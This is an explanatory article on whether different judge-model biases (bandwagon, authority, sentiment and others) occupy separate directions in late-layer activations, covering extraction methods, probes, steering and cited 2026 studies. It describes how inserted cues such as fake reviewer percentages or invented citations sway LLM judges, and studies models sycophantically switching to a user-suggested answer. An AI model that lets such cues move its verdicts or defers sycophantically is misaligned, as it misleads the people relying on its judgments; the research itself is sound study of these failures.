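# Bias directions in the late layers of language models: whether they separate by bias type, and what that shows about how models judge

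## Background: biased verdicts, activations and three meanings of "separate"

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges to rank systems on benchmarks and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, as the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. A judge's verdict can shift with cues, which are features of the prompt unrelated to the answer's quality, such as a famous name above the answer, a citation, or a remark that most readers liked it. A bias type is a class of cues together with the shift in verdict it causes.

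Researchers first studied these biases by changing the prompt and watching the score. More recently, they have examined the numbers a model computes while reaching a verdict and tried to match each bias type to a direction in the space of those numbers. Two studies from July 2026 do this for several bias types at once. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers models that score answers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers models that answer multiple-choice questions. Both examine whether different biases have different directions, and the answer depends largely on what "different" means.

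### How a cue moves a verdict

In the simplest setting, a judge receives instructions and an answer, and must return a whole number from 1 to 10. One of Xu and colleagues' questions asks where a man is when he lies on soft moss and looks up at trees. The answer under review reasons that moss and trees are typical of a forest, and correctly picks "forest". A second version is identical except for a line added at the end: "19% of previous reviewers rated this response as high-quality." If the judge gives the first version a 6 and the second a 4, the bias is the two-point difference.

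Let s(x) be the score for a prompt x, and let T be a change that doesn't affect the facts or the logic of the answer. For an unbiased judge, the average of s(T(x)) equals the average of s(x). Xu and colleagues count any significant gap between the two as scoring bias.

In a real poll, a bad rating from reviewers would be evidence about the answer, and a sensible person might mark the answer down too. In these experiments, a template produces the note and the percentage carries no information about the answer, but nothing in the judge's input indicates this. Calling the shift a bias is a convention that is easier to justify for some cues, such as extra length, than for others.

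*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes several real cases of biased verdicts. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared two answers about trends in extreme poverty and chose answer A, which was ranked higher in the dataset. When the researchers added a made-up web address to answer B, the model chose B instead. In another, GPT-4o gave a polished answer 7 points when it was shown alone and 8 when the prompt also included its revision history. The second case shows how single examples can mislead, because GPT-4o's average score across the whole test set fell from 7.44 without the history to 7.20 with it.

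### The catalogue of bias types

According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues described position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias when they introduced the benchmarks MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and Koo and colleagues added others, including a bias toward majority opinion. Ye and colleagues then collected these and expanded the list to twelve types.

| Bias type | What shifts the verdict | Example |
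|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers | Swapping first and second place |
| Verbosity | Length without new content | A padded version of the same claim |
| Compassion-fade | The name of the model behind an answer | "GPT-4" instead of an anonymous label |
| Bandwagon | Majority opinion | "90% believe" that one answer is better |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail | One assistant "loves eating pasta" |
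| Fallacy-oversight | A correct result that hides bad reasoning | Faulty steps, right conclusion |
| Authority | A citation, quotation or web address | An invented book reference |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | The same answer in an angry voice |
| Diversity | The author's stated identity | A line naming the author as a refugee |
| Chain-of-thought | Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | An instruction to solve the question first |
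| Self-enhancement | The judge's own authorship | Higher scores for its own answers |
| Refinement-aware | News that the answer is a revision | The revision history in the prompt |

Some entries in the table are not strictly cues. Fallacy-oversight is a failure to notice real errors, and step-by-step reasoning changes how the judge works, often improving its accuracy. The types that matter most for studying directions are those a researcher can add or remove without changing the substance of the answer, such as bandwagon, authority, sentiment, diversity and refinement.

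Ye and colleagues ran six judge models from 2024 with and without each bias. For most bias types, they measured how often the verdict stayed the same, which they call the robustness rate. Because the judges' output was partly random, they also repeated the unchanged prompt to get a consistency rate for comparison. Claude 3.5 repeated its verdict in 91.5% of cases when the prompt was unchanged. Adding an identity label made almost no difference (91.4%), but adding a majority opinion lowered the rate to 61.0%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the two cues lowered the rate by about the same amount, from 90.6% to 67.9% with the identity label and 68.8% with the majority opinion.

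These models are old and the two tests had only 150 examples each, but Claude 3.5 seems to have at least two unrelated susceptibilities, while GPT-3.5-Turbo may have only one. The main reason to examine a model's activations is that behaviour can't show whether one mechanism or several are responsible. A single mechanism might respond strongly to one cue and weakly to another, and two mechanisms might happen to be equally strong.

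Later catalogues classify biases differently. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also has twelve types, but sorts them into four categories and counts only cases where the judge was right before the cue was added, to distinguish bias from ordinary error. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) defines nine types for judges that handle images as well as text, and tests 26 such judges. *BiasScope* (2026) argues that no handmade list will cover every bias, and proposes searching for them automatically. Bias types are researchers' labels, and a model's internals may not divide the same way.

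### From tokens to a verdict

A language model cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that both central studies use, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through 32 layers. A layer doesn't replace the vector. It computes an update from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update on:

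new vector = old vector + the layer's output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the vector for the text so far and γ(y) is a fixed vector for y. If the product λ · γ is 3 for the token "6" and 2 for the token "4", the judge is about 2.7 times as likely to answer 6 as 4. If a cue lowers the product for "6" to 1 and leaves the product for "4" at 2, the judge is about 2.7 times as likely to answer 4 as 6. A cue can change the score only by changing λ, because the probabilities depend on nothing else in the prompt.

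This is one reason researchers read the last token before the verdict. The other is that information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vectors for the word "moss" can't reflect a reviewers' note that comes later. Only the last token's vectors can reflect the whole prompt. Xu and colleagues record the activation just before the score, at every layer, and Gupta and colleagues do the same just before the answer letter. Gupta and colleagues add that this captures the state in which the model settles on an answer, and leaves out the computation at earlier positions.

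"Late layers" means roughly the last third of a model's layers, starting at about layer 22 in a 32-layer model. Because models differ in depth (Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42), relative depth is often more convenient than layer number. Layer 25 of 32, for example, has a relative depth of 0.78.

### Properties as directions

Because nobody can read 4,096 numbers one by one, most work on activations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level properties of a text correspond to directions in activation space. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists some of the evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark found a direction along which a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones on many topics. A bias direction is a proposed direction of the same kind, a vector of length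 1 along which an activation's position should track whether the bias is affecting the model.

The linear representation hypothesis combines several claims. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines a concept's direction as one that makes the attribute more probable when added to the model's vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model stores properties as directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of such hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. So a direction that predicts a bias well may not change the verdict when added to the model's vector.

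A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the common view that networks represent features along these nearly perpendicular directions, with a little interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each feature. If this is right, we should expect a small overlap between two bias directions even when they are unrelated.

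The hypothesis remains unproven. Researchers have found features that take more than one dimension to describe. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that not all representations are perfectly linear, but notes that methods which edit activations depend on representations being roughly linear.

### Four measurements

**Cosine similarity** measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it gives 0, which means they are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions give −1.

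The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along one unit vector, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the average for unrelated directions.

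That figure assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere, but real activations vary far more along some axes than along others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the spread would be 0.1 instead of 0.016. Cosines also depend on the choice of inner product, which training does not determine, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Two directions with a cosine above chance can still differ greatly. At a cosine of 0.3, one direction accounts for only 9% of the other's squared length.

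A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation and a direction, then compares the result with a threshold. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a dot product of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. If the threshold is 1.5, the probe classifies the cue as present.

**AUROC** measures how well a probe separates positive from negative examples without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three biased prompts score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.9, and three clean ones score 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The biased prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.9 against 1.1), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction still separates the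 two groups, but the negative examples tend to score higher.

**Steering** changes the activation instead of reading it. The researcher adds a multiple α of the direction v at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Subtracting twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier activation (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this result with the direction is 0, so the probe no longer detects the cue. If the judge's score rises from 4 to 6, the direction has some causal influence on the verdict. If the score stays at 4, the probe was reading something that the later layers don't use, at least not in that form.

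### Three meanings of "separate"

Two bias types are *distinguishable* if a classifier or a map can tell them apart using the model's activations. They are *geometrically distinct* if their directions have a low cosine similarity. They are *functionally distinct* if steering along one type's direction has little effect on the other type's bias. None of these properties reliably implies another, though they are easy to confuse.

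A toy judge with three-number activations illustrates this. A clean answer has the activation (0, 0, 0) and gets 6 points. A bad-reviews note moves the activation to (1, 3, 0), and a missing-citation note moves it to (1, 0, 3). A classifier can tell the two shifted activations apart, and their cosine is only 0.1, so bandwagon and authority bias are separate in this model by the first two tests.

Whether they are functionally distinct depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose judge A's score is 6 minus the first entry. Judge B also starts from 6 but ignores the first entry. It subtracts a third of the second entry if that entry is positive, and does the same with the third. Both judges give 5 points to an answer with either note. Now suppose we subtract a shift from the activation of the answer with the missing-citation note.

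| | Missing-citation note | After subtracting the authority shift | After subtracting the bandwagon shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge B | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Subtracting the bandwagon shift leaves (0, −3, 3). Judge A's score depends only on the first entry, which is back to 0, so subtracting the "wrong" direction fully corrects it. In judge B, the third entry still takes a point off the score. The activations and cosines are identical in the two judges, but the two biases are functionally distinct only in judge B.

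A high cosine is an equally unreliable guide to whether two biases are functionally distinct. Changing the first entry of both shifts from 1 to 9 raises the cosine to 0.9, but Judge B ignores that entry, so its scores don't change and its two biases remain functionally distinct.

Distinguishability is the easiest of the three to meet. Shifts of (1, 3, 0) and (2, 6, 0) have a cosine of 1, but a classifier can still separate them by size. In a real model, telling cues apart may be even easier, because a note about reviewers and a note about citations contain different words, and activations carry traces of the words in the prompt. A classifier that identifies the cue may be using only those traces, which may play no part in the verdict.

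Gupta and colleagues use "functional" more broadly, to include a test that uses the direction for one bias type as a probe for another. Such a test changes nothing in the model, so by itself it can't distinguish judge A from judge B.

### What depends on the answer

If every cue pushed a model along one shared direction, that would suggest a general susceptibility, with reviewers' notes, citations and a user's guess all triggering the same response. Gupta and colleagues point out that separate labels would then be misleading, since the biases would be aspects of one representation. An engineer could monitor a single projection for signs of bias, and subtracting a single vector might help even against cues that nobody has catalogued.

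Separate directions would suggest several susceptibilities, perhaps with different origins in training, and each would need its own detector and repair. Gaps in the catalogues would then be a practical problem, because an unlisted bias would have no known direction, and the detectors for listed biases could miss it.

The relevant meaning of "separate" also depends on the use. A monitor that has to report which bias is present only needs the types to be distinguishable. A repair depends on whether the types are functionally separate. In judge A, subtracting one vector would correct for both cues, whatever the cosine between their directions, but subtracting it from a clean answer would raise the score from 6 to 7.

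## How a bias direction is extracted

Researchers extract a bias direction by comparing two sets of activations and summarising the difference as one vector. Which examples they put in each set and how they summarise the difference both affect how similar two bias types appear.

### Earlier methods

The basic method predates the work on judges. Activation addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023) takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it to the activations on a new prompt. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) averages such differences over many pairs. Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues, 2023) uses labelled examples to find directions linked to truthful answers, then shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. In representation engineering,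 Zou and colleagues (2023) used the main axis along which differences in activations vary, instead of their average.

*Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies these tools to bias. Its method, SteerFair, is for models that favour an answer because of its position. Such a preference follows a simple rule, such as "always choose the first option", so the researchers can easily write texts that imitate it. They append "yes" to a question that ends with "Answer yes or no", and "no" to the same question when it ends with "Answer no or yes". Both texts follow the rule whatever the right answer is, so nobody has to label the questions. SteerFair records each attention head's output at the last token of many such texts, finds the direction along which these outputs vary most, and subtracts it when the model answers real questions.

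On a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, SteerFair reduced the standard deviation of LLaVA-13B's accuracy across option orders from 0.126 to 0.054, while average accuracy stayed at about 71%. Directions extracted from one dataset often worked on another with the same task. The method made no significant difference to a second model, InstructBLIP, on one of the three benchmarks.

SteerFair can't show whether biases are separate, for two reasons. First, it uses only texts that follow a rule, with no contrasting texts, so the axis of greatest variation could reflect the subject of the questions. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the general point that the direction of largest variance need not be the one that changes the behaviour. Second, SteerFair makes the directions for different rules perpendicular before averaging them. This removes any overlap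 before it can be measured, even between two rules whose directions have a cosine of 0.9.

### From paired prompts to activations

Xu and colleagues make a positive and a negative version of each answer for seven bias types. For prestige, they put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer. For refinement, they add a note about careful revision or one calling the answer raw AI output. For bandwagon and diversity, they also add lines and leave the answer itself unchanged. For authority, a language model inserts either an invented reference or "[citation needed]" tags. For verbosity and sentiment, it rewrites the prose.

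A lower score would be fair if rewriting made an answer worse. To check this, six graduate students compared 500 rewritten answers with the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. Average ratings for both types of rewrite were within 0.06 of 3. In a second check, raters gave nearly equal marks to answers with and without bandwagon, authority, diversity and refinement cues. People didn't notice a quality difference that would justify the judge's lower scores.

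Gupta and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to one letter. For example, the user may suggest an answer, or the prompt may contain a made-up earlier reply in which the model chose that letter. Other cues are irrelevant facts and arguments, or worked examples with wrong answers or misleading patterns. Each cued prompt has a matching prompt with the same question and no cue.

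Both studies use the last token's activations. Xu and colleagues also tried averaging the activations of all the tokens in the prompt, which gave similar results but noisier directions. Xu and colleagues extract one direction per layer, while Gupta and colleagues join the layers end to end, so a direction in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. Gupta and colleagues also split this vector by layer to see where the information lies. On Llama, the best single layer (layer 17, just past the middle of the network) reached an average AUROC of 0.82 at predicting when the model would follow the cue, compared with 0.74 for the joined vector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the early layers add noise.

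### Choosing the contrast

For each pair i, Xu and colleagues subtract the activation of the clean prompt from that of the cued prompt:

Δᵢ = h(cuedᵢ) − h(cleanᵢ)

They keep only pairs whose score moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction. For example, they keep a pair if a bad-reviews note lowers the answer's score from 6 to 4, but not if it lowers the score only to 5. They reason that if a cue doesn't move the score, there is no unfair verdict to explain.

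This filter is sensible, but it means some directions describe the typical effect of a cue and others describe an exception. On Llama-3.1-8B, the negative bandwagon cue lowers the average score by 1.56 points, and the negative sentiment cue lowers it by 0.07. As a simplified example, if every score either fell by exactly 2 points or stayed the same, 78% of the bandwagon pairs would pass the filter, but only 3.5% of the sentiment pairs would. The sentiment direction would then come from the few answers on which the judge reacted unusually strongly to tone.

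Three of Xu and colleagues' six estimators use a stricter selection. They compare clean activations with the cued activations that lie far from the clean ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the clean activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. The formula measures distance relative to that spread. If clean activations have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, a move of 3 units gives a distance of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. A cued activation counts as "far" if its distance exceeds that of 90% of clean ones. The researchers apply this filter only to negative cues that passed the 2-point test, so these estimators use examples selected by both outcome and position.

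Gupta and colleagues compare cued prompts with other cued prompts. They start from questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. If the model switches to the cue's letter when the cue is present, they count the pair as flipped, and if it keeps the right answer, they count it as resisted. They leave out cues that happen to point to the right answer. The direction for one bias type in one dataset is

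d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖

where each μ is the mean activation on the cued prompts in that group. The clean prompts only help to sort the examples and never enter the subtraction. Most bias types have four datasets, and the researchers average the four directions with equal weight and scale the result back to length 1.

This contrast needs examples of both outcomes. One of the five instruction-tuned models, OLMo-2-7B, followed the made-up earlier reply about 99% of the time, and two of the four datasets had no resisted examples. Xu and colleagues' contrast would still work for such a model.

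Some groups are also small, which makes the estimated direction noisy. For irrelevant facts on the benchmark TruthfulQA, the model Gemma-2-9B has 21 flipped examples and 395 resisted ones. Suppose activations scatter around each group's mean with a total variance 20 times the squared distance between the two true means. The expected squared error in the estimated difference is then 20 × (1/21 + 1/395) ≈ 1.0 times that squared distance. In a space with this many dimensions, the error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimate has a cosine of only about 0.7 with the true direction. Two estimates this noisy would have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other even if both biases had the same direction, so noise makes bias types look more separate than they are.

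### Six ways to estimate the vector

Gupta and colleagues use the difference of means throughout. Xu and colleagues compare six estimators. The first three in the table summarise the shifts Δᵢ, and the others find a boundary between clean and far activations.

| Estimator | Vector before scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ Δᵢ |
| Geometric median | the m that minimises Σ ‖Δᵢ − m‖ |
| Top principal component | the unit vector v that maximises the variance of v · Δᵢ |
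| Linear discriminant | the v that maximises (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v) |
| Logistic classifier | the w that minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) |
| Support vector machine | the w that minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))² |

S_B measures the spread between the two groups' means, and S_W measures the spread within the groups. In the last two rows, yᵢ is +1 for a far activation and −1 for a clean one, b is an offset found in the same fit, cᵢ compensates for unequal group sizes, and C is 1.

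The **geometric median** is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If three shifts are (1, 0) and a fourth is (1, 8), their mean is (1, 2), which points mostly along the second axis because of one example. Their geometric median is (1, 0).

The **top principal component** can miss the shared shift completely. For example, the shifts (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1) have a mean of (4, 0) but vary only along the second axis, so their top component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* shows that if a cue adds the same vector to every activation, the mean of the differences recovers that vector but principal component analysis often doesn't.

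Xu and colleagues describe their shifts as "centered" before estimation, which normally means subtracting the average. Taken literally, that would make the mean estimator zero. A variant in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, avoids this by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves Δᵢ/2 and −Δᵢ/2. These average to zero without further centring, and in the example their top component is (1, 0), the direction of the shared shift. A principal component has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same axis, so *EasySteer* flips the vector if the positive examples have a lower average projection than the negative ones.

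The **linear discriminant** is computed directly as S_W⁻¹(μ_far − μ_clean), which is the difference between the two means, adjusted to give less weight to axes along which activations vary a lot within each class. The **logistic classifier** and the **support vector machine** instead find a boundary by adjusting it repeatedly. Every example has some influence on the logistic classifier's boundary, while examples safely on the correct side have no effect on the support vector machine's.

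The last step is to divide the vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). This lets a researcher set the strength of steering separately, but it discards how far the cue moved the activation. Xu and colleagues justify the step with the finding that, before the final layer, cued and clean activations differ in average length by less than 2%. They conclude that the bias lies in the shift's direction, not its size. But two activations of the same length can be far apart. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, and the shift between them has length about 4.5. A strong cue and a weak one could therefore produce shifts of very different sizes without changing the length of the activations.

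### How well the estimators agree

Xu and colleagues compared the six vectors at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the cosines over negative authority, bandwagon and refinement cues. The three summaries of shifts agree closely, with cosines from 0.93 to 0.98. So do the three boundary methods, at 0.91 to 0.95. Agreement across the two families is much lower:

| | Linear discriminant | Logistic classifier | Support vector machine |
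|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Geometric median | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Top principal component | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

These values are far above chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two families converge on a common axis without sharing a training signal, but that seems too strong because the far activations are a subset of the cued activations that produce the shifts. Both families are therefore derived partly from the same examples.

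Some agreement is also mathematically guaranteed. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the cosine between a difference of means and the matching linear discriminant is always positive, as long as activations vary somewhat along every axis. The two directions coincide only if the difference of means lies along a principal axis of the within-group spread (an eigenvector of S_W). A positive cosine is therefore not evidence of a special bias axis. The size of the cosine is more informative, and 0.6 isn't very high.

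A two-axis example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a cue shifts the mean activation by (3, 1), and activations within each group have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The linear discriminant divides each entry of the mean shift by the variance along that axis, which gives (1/3, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. They differ because the mean shift describes the cue's average effect, while the discriminant describes the change that is easiest to detect against the background variation. The filter for far activations probably widens the gap, because the Mahalanobis distance also gives more weight to shifts along axes with little variation.

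Xu and colleagues' mean-difference and logistic directions have a cosine of 0.62, which is lower than in some other work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the same two estimators for compassion and honesty in two models. The average cosines were 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The lowest value came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples overlapped most. When groups overlap, the logistic boundary rotates to classify the difficult examples, so the logistic direction moves away from the line between the means.

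### Is there one direction?

A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, and one vector accounts for 36% of the other's squared length. Bandwagon directions from two different estimators could be further apart than the bandwagon and authority directions from a single estimator. A cosine between two bias types therefore means little unless the same estimator produced both vectors.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "the bias direction" is shorthand. They describe each bias as a subspace of three to five dimensions, and each estimator as a way of picking one representative direction inside it. At layer 25, the first principal component captures 39% to 47% of the variance in the shifts for a given bias type, the first three capture 71% to 79%, and the first five capture 84% to 89%. But these percentages measure variation around the average shift, so they mostly describe how the cue's effect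 differs from one answer to another. If a cue shifted every activation identically, there would be no such variation, but the cue would still have a clear direction.

Steering may not identify a unique vector either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences with principal components of the activations for several traits. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their behavioural effects were nearly the same, differing by less than 0.27 on a standardised scale in every condition. The paper concludes that the extraction method doesn't determine a unique steering direction. Two vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect, so the result is most convincing for traits that both vectors changed substantially.

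The best choice of vector probably depends on its purpose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well positive and negative examples separate along different directions in 36 datasets. Separation along the mean-difference direction correlated strongly with separation along the logistic direction, but not significantly with separation along the linear discriminant. *FairSteer* (2025), a method for reducing unfair answers, uses a linear classifier to detect signs of bias in the activations and a separate steering vector, computed from contrasting prompts, to correct them.

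### Testing on new data

A direction has thousands of dimensions but is often built from only a few hundred examples, so it can fit chance patterns in those examples. Gupta and colleagues guard against this by building a direction from three of a bias type's four datasets and using it as a probe on the fourth. They hold out each dataset in turn and compare the AUROC with the average for 50 random directions. Xu and colleagues split their data by question and reserve three of their nine benchmarks for testing.

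These tests can't detect a confound that is present in all the data. If a model followed the cue mostly on hard questions in all four datasets, a direction that tracked only difficulty would pass Gupta and colleagues' test.

The researchers also checked whether the direction might partly encode a preference for particular answer letters. The model is about to output the letter the cue recommends in the flipped group and the correct letter in the resisted group, so the two groups could contain different proportions of As and Cs. The researchers removed examples until the letters were balanced within each group and computed the directions again. Average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any of the five models, and the new directions had average cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with the old ones. Not every dataset had enough examples for this check, but a preference for particular letters seems to explain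 little of the result.

### What each contrast removes

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of examples share. Xu and colleagues compare the same question and answer with and without a cue, so the question's subject and difficulty largely cancel. The cue's wording and the presence of an extra note in the prompt remain. Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of cue in both sets, so the cue largely cancels. This leaves whatever distinguishes the questions where the cue swayed the model, possibly including their difficulty.

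Gupta and colleagues used each model's base version, the network before alignment tuning, to test whether question difficulty could explain the signal. They gave it the questions without cues and checked whether its activations predicted where the tuned model would later give in to a cue. In four of the five model families, the average AUROC for each bias type was between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. The directions from the tuned models reached 0.67 to 0.83 on cued prompts. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the signal, but a tuned model may represent its own uncertainty in ways that its base version doesn't. Running the same check on the tuned models' activations would be more conclusive.

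Correctness is harder to rule out, because by construction every flipped example ends in a wrong answer and every resisted one in a right answer. Part of the direction could therefore represent "this answer is wrong", whatever the cue, even if the letters are balanced. Xu and colleagues' contrast has a similar weakness, because every pair for a negative cue ends in a lower score.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model's activations have four axes: "note present", "content of cue A", "content of cue B" and "lower the score". On average, cue A shifts the activation by (3, 2, 0, 1) and cue B shifts it by (3, 0, 2, 1). The dot product is 9 + 1 = 10 and each vector's squared length is 14, so the cosine is 10/14, or about 0.71. The two biases look similar mostly because both prompts contain a note.

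Now suppose the clean prompts also contain a note, but one with no bearing on quality. The first axis cancels, which leaves (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The cosine falls to 0.20, so the biases look nearly unrelated. On the last axis alone, the cosine is 1, because both cues lower the score in the same way.

Selecting examples by outcome changes the cosine again. Suppose each cue sways the judge half the time, with a shift of 2 on the last axis when it does and 0 when it doesn't, so the average shifts are the same as before. If the researcher keeps only the pairs whose score moved, as Xu and colleagues do, the shift on the last axis doubles and the cosine rises to 13/17, or 0.76. If the researcher subtracts the unflipped cases from the flipped ones, as Gupta and colleagues do, only the shift on the last axis remains and the cosine is 1.

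That last result assumes that the model represents the cue's content equally strongly in both cases. If the model is swayed by the cue when it represents the content more strongly, say at 3 units instead of 1, some of the content remains after the subtraction.

| Contrast | Cue A | Cue B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued minus clean | (3, 2, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 2, 1) | 0.71 |
| Cued minus clean, only where the score moved | (3, 2, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 2, 2) | 0.76 |
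| Cued minus neutral note | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0.20 |
| Flipped minus resisted, equal content | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 1.00 |
| Flipped minus resisted, unequal content | (0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.50 |

Question difficulty would add a fifth axis. If the flipped questions are 2 units harder for both cues, the cosine in the last row rises from 0.50 to 8/12, or 0.67, even though difficulty is unrelated to either cue.

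All of these cosines are correct for the same model, but they measure different things. Anyone asking whether the two biases are separate must first decide whether the presence of a note, or a lower score, counts as part of the bias. Xu and colleagues' prompts would allow a stricter contrast for some types. Their positive and negative bandwagon notes differ only in the percentage, so subtracting one from the other would remove the note's presence and most of its text.

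*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a similar effect in a real speech-processing model. The study computed a direction for each emotion from recordings of ten speakers. When it built the directions from separate halves of the group, so that no two emotions being compared shared a speaker, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared. The split also measured how consistent each emotion's direction was across speakers. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with a second anger direction from other speakers and 0.60 with the direction for surprise, so it was almost as close to surprise as to the other estimate of anger.

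## Evidence from maps of activations in judge models

Xu and colleagues argue that each bias type shifts a judge's activations in its own direction, and that these directions become clearer in the late layers. Much of their evidence consists of two-dimensional maps that compare activations with and without cues.

### What the judges read

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, 4,500 in all. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), general and graduate-level knowledge (MMLU and GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), school science (ARC-Challenge), medicine (PubMedQA), social reasoning (SocialMaze) and stereotypes (BBQ). For each question, one of six language models, chosen at random, wrote an answer. Making a positive and a negative version of each answer for each of the seven bias types gave 63,000 altered answers.

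Seven judge models scored the answers. The researchers recorded activations in three of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and most of the geometric results come from Llama. Under the default prompt, judges must score strictly, give 7 or more only to "truly exceptional answers", and output a single number without any reasoning. The strict instructions lower the average score of clean answers from about 8.5 to about 5.5, which leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

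The prompt templates that Xu and colleagues print have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the templates are complete, a judge given "the answer is (B)" isn't given the options. It can check the arithmetic in a solution, but not whether the solution fits the problem. It has little besides the answer's style and any accompanying notes on which to base its judgment, so the experiment may overstate how easily cues sway a judge that is also given the question.

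The notes are also inside the markers that enclose the answer, so they are part of the text the judge has to grade. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the claim about majority opinion is in the judge's instructions instead.

### Which cues moved the score

On Llama-3.1-8B, clean answers average 5.84 points. The cues change this average as follows:

| Bias type | Positive cue | Negative cue |
|---|---|---|
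| Bandwagon | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Diversity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Refinement | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Prestige | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Negative cues lower scores by 0.70 points on average, while positive ones raise them by only 0.07. All seven judges show this asymmetry. Their average penalties range from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3-14B), and their average gains from 0.02 to 0.24. These averages overstate the gains because they leave out positive bandwagon and diversity cues, which lowered Llama's scores.

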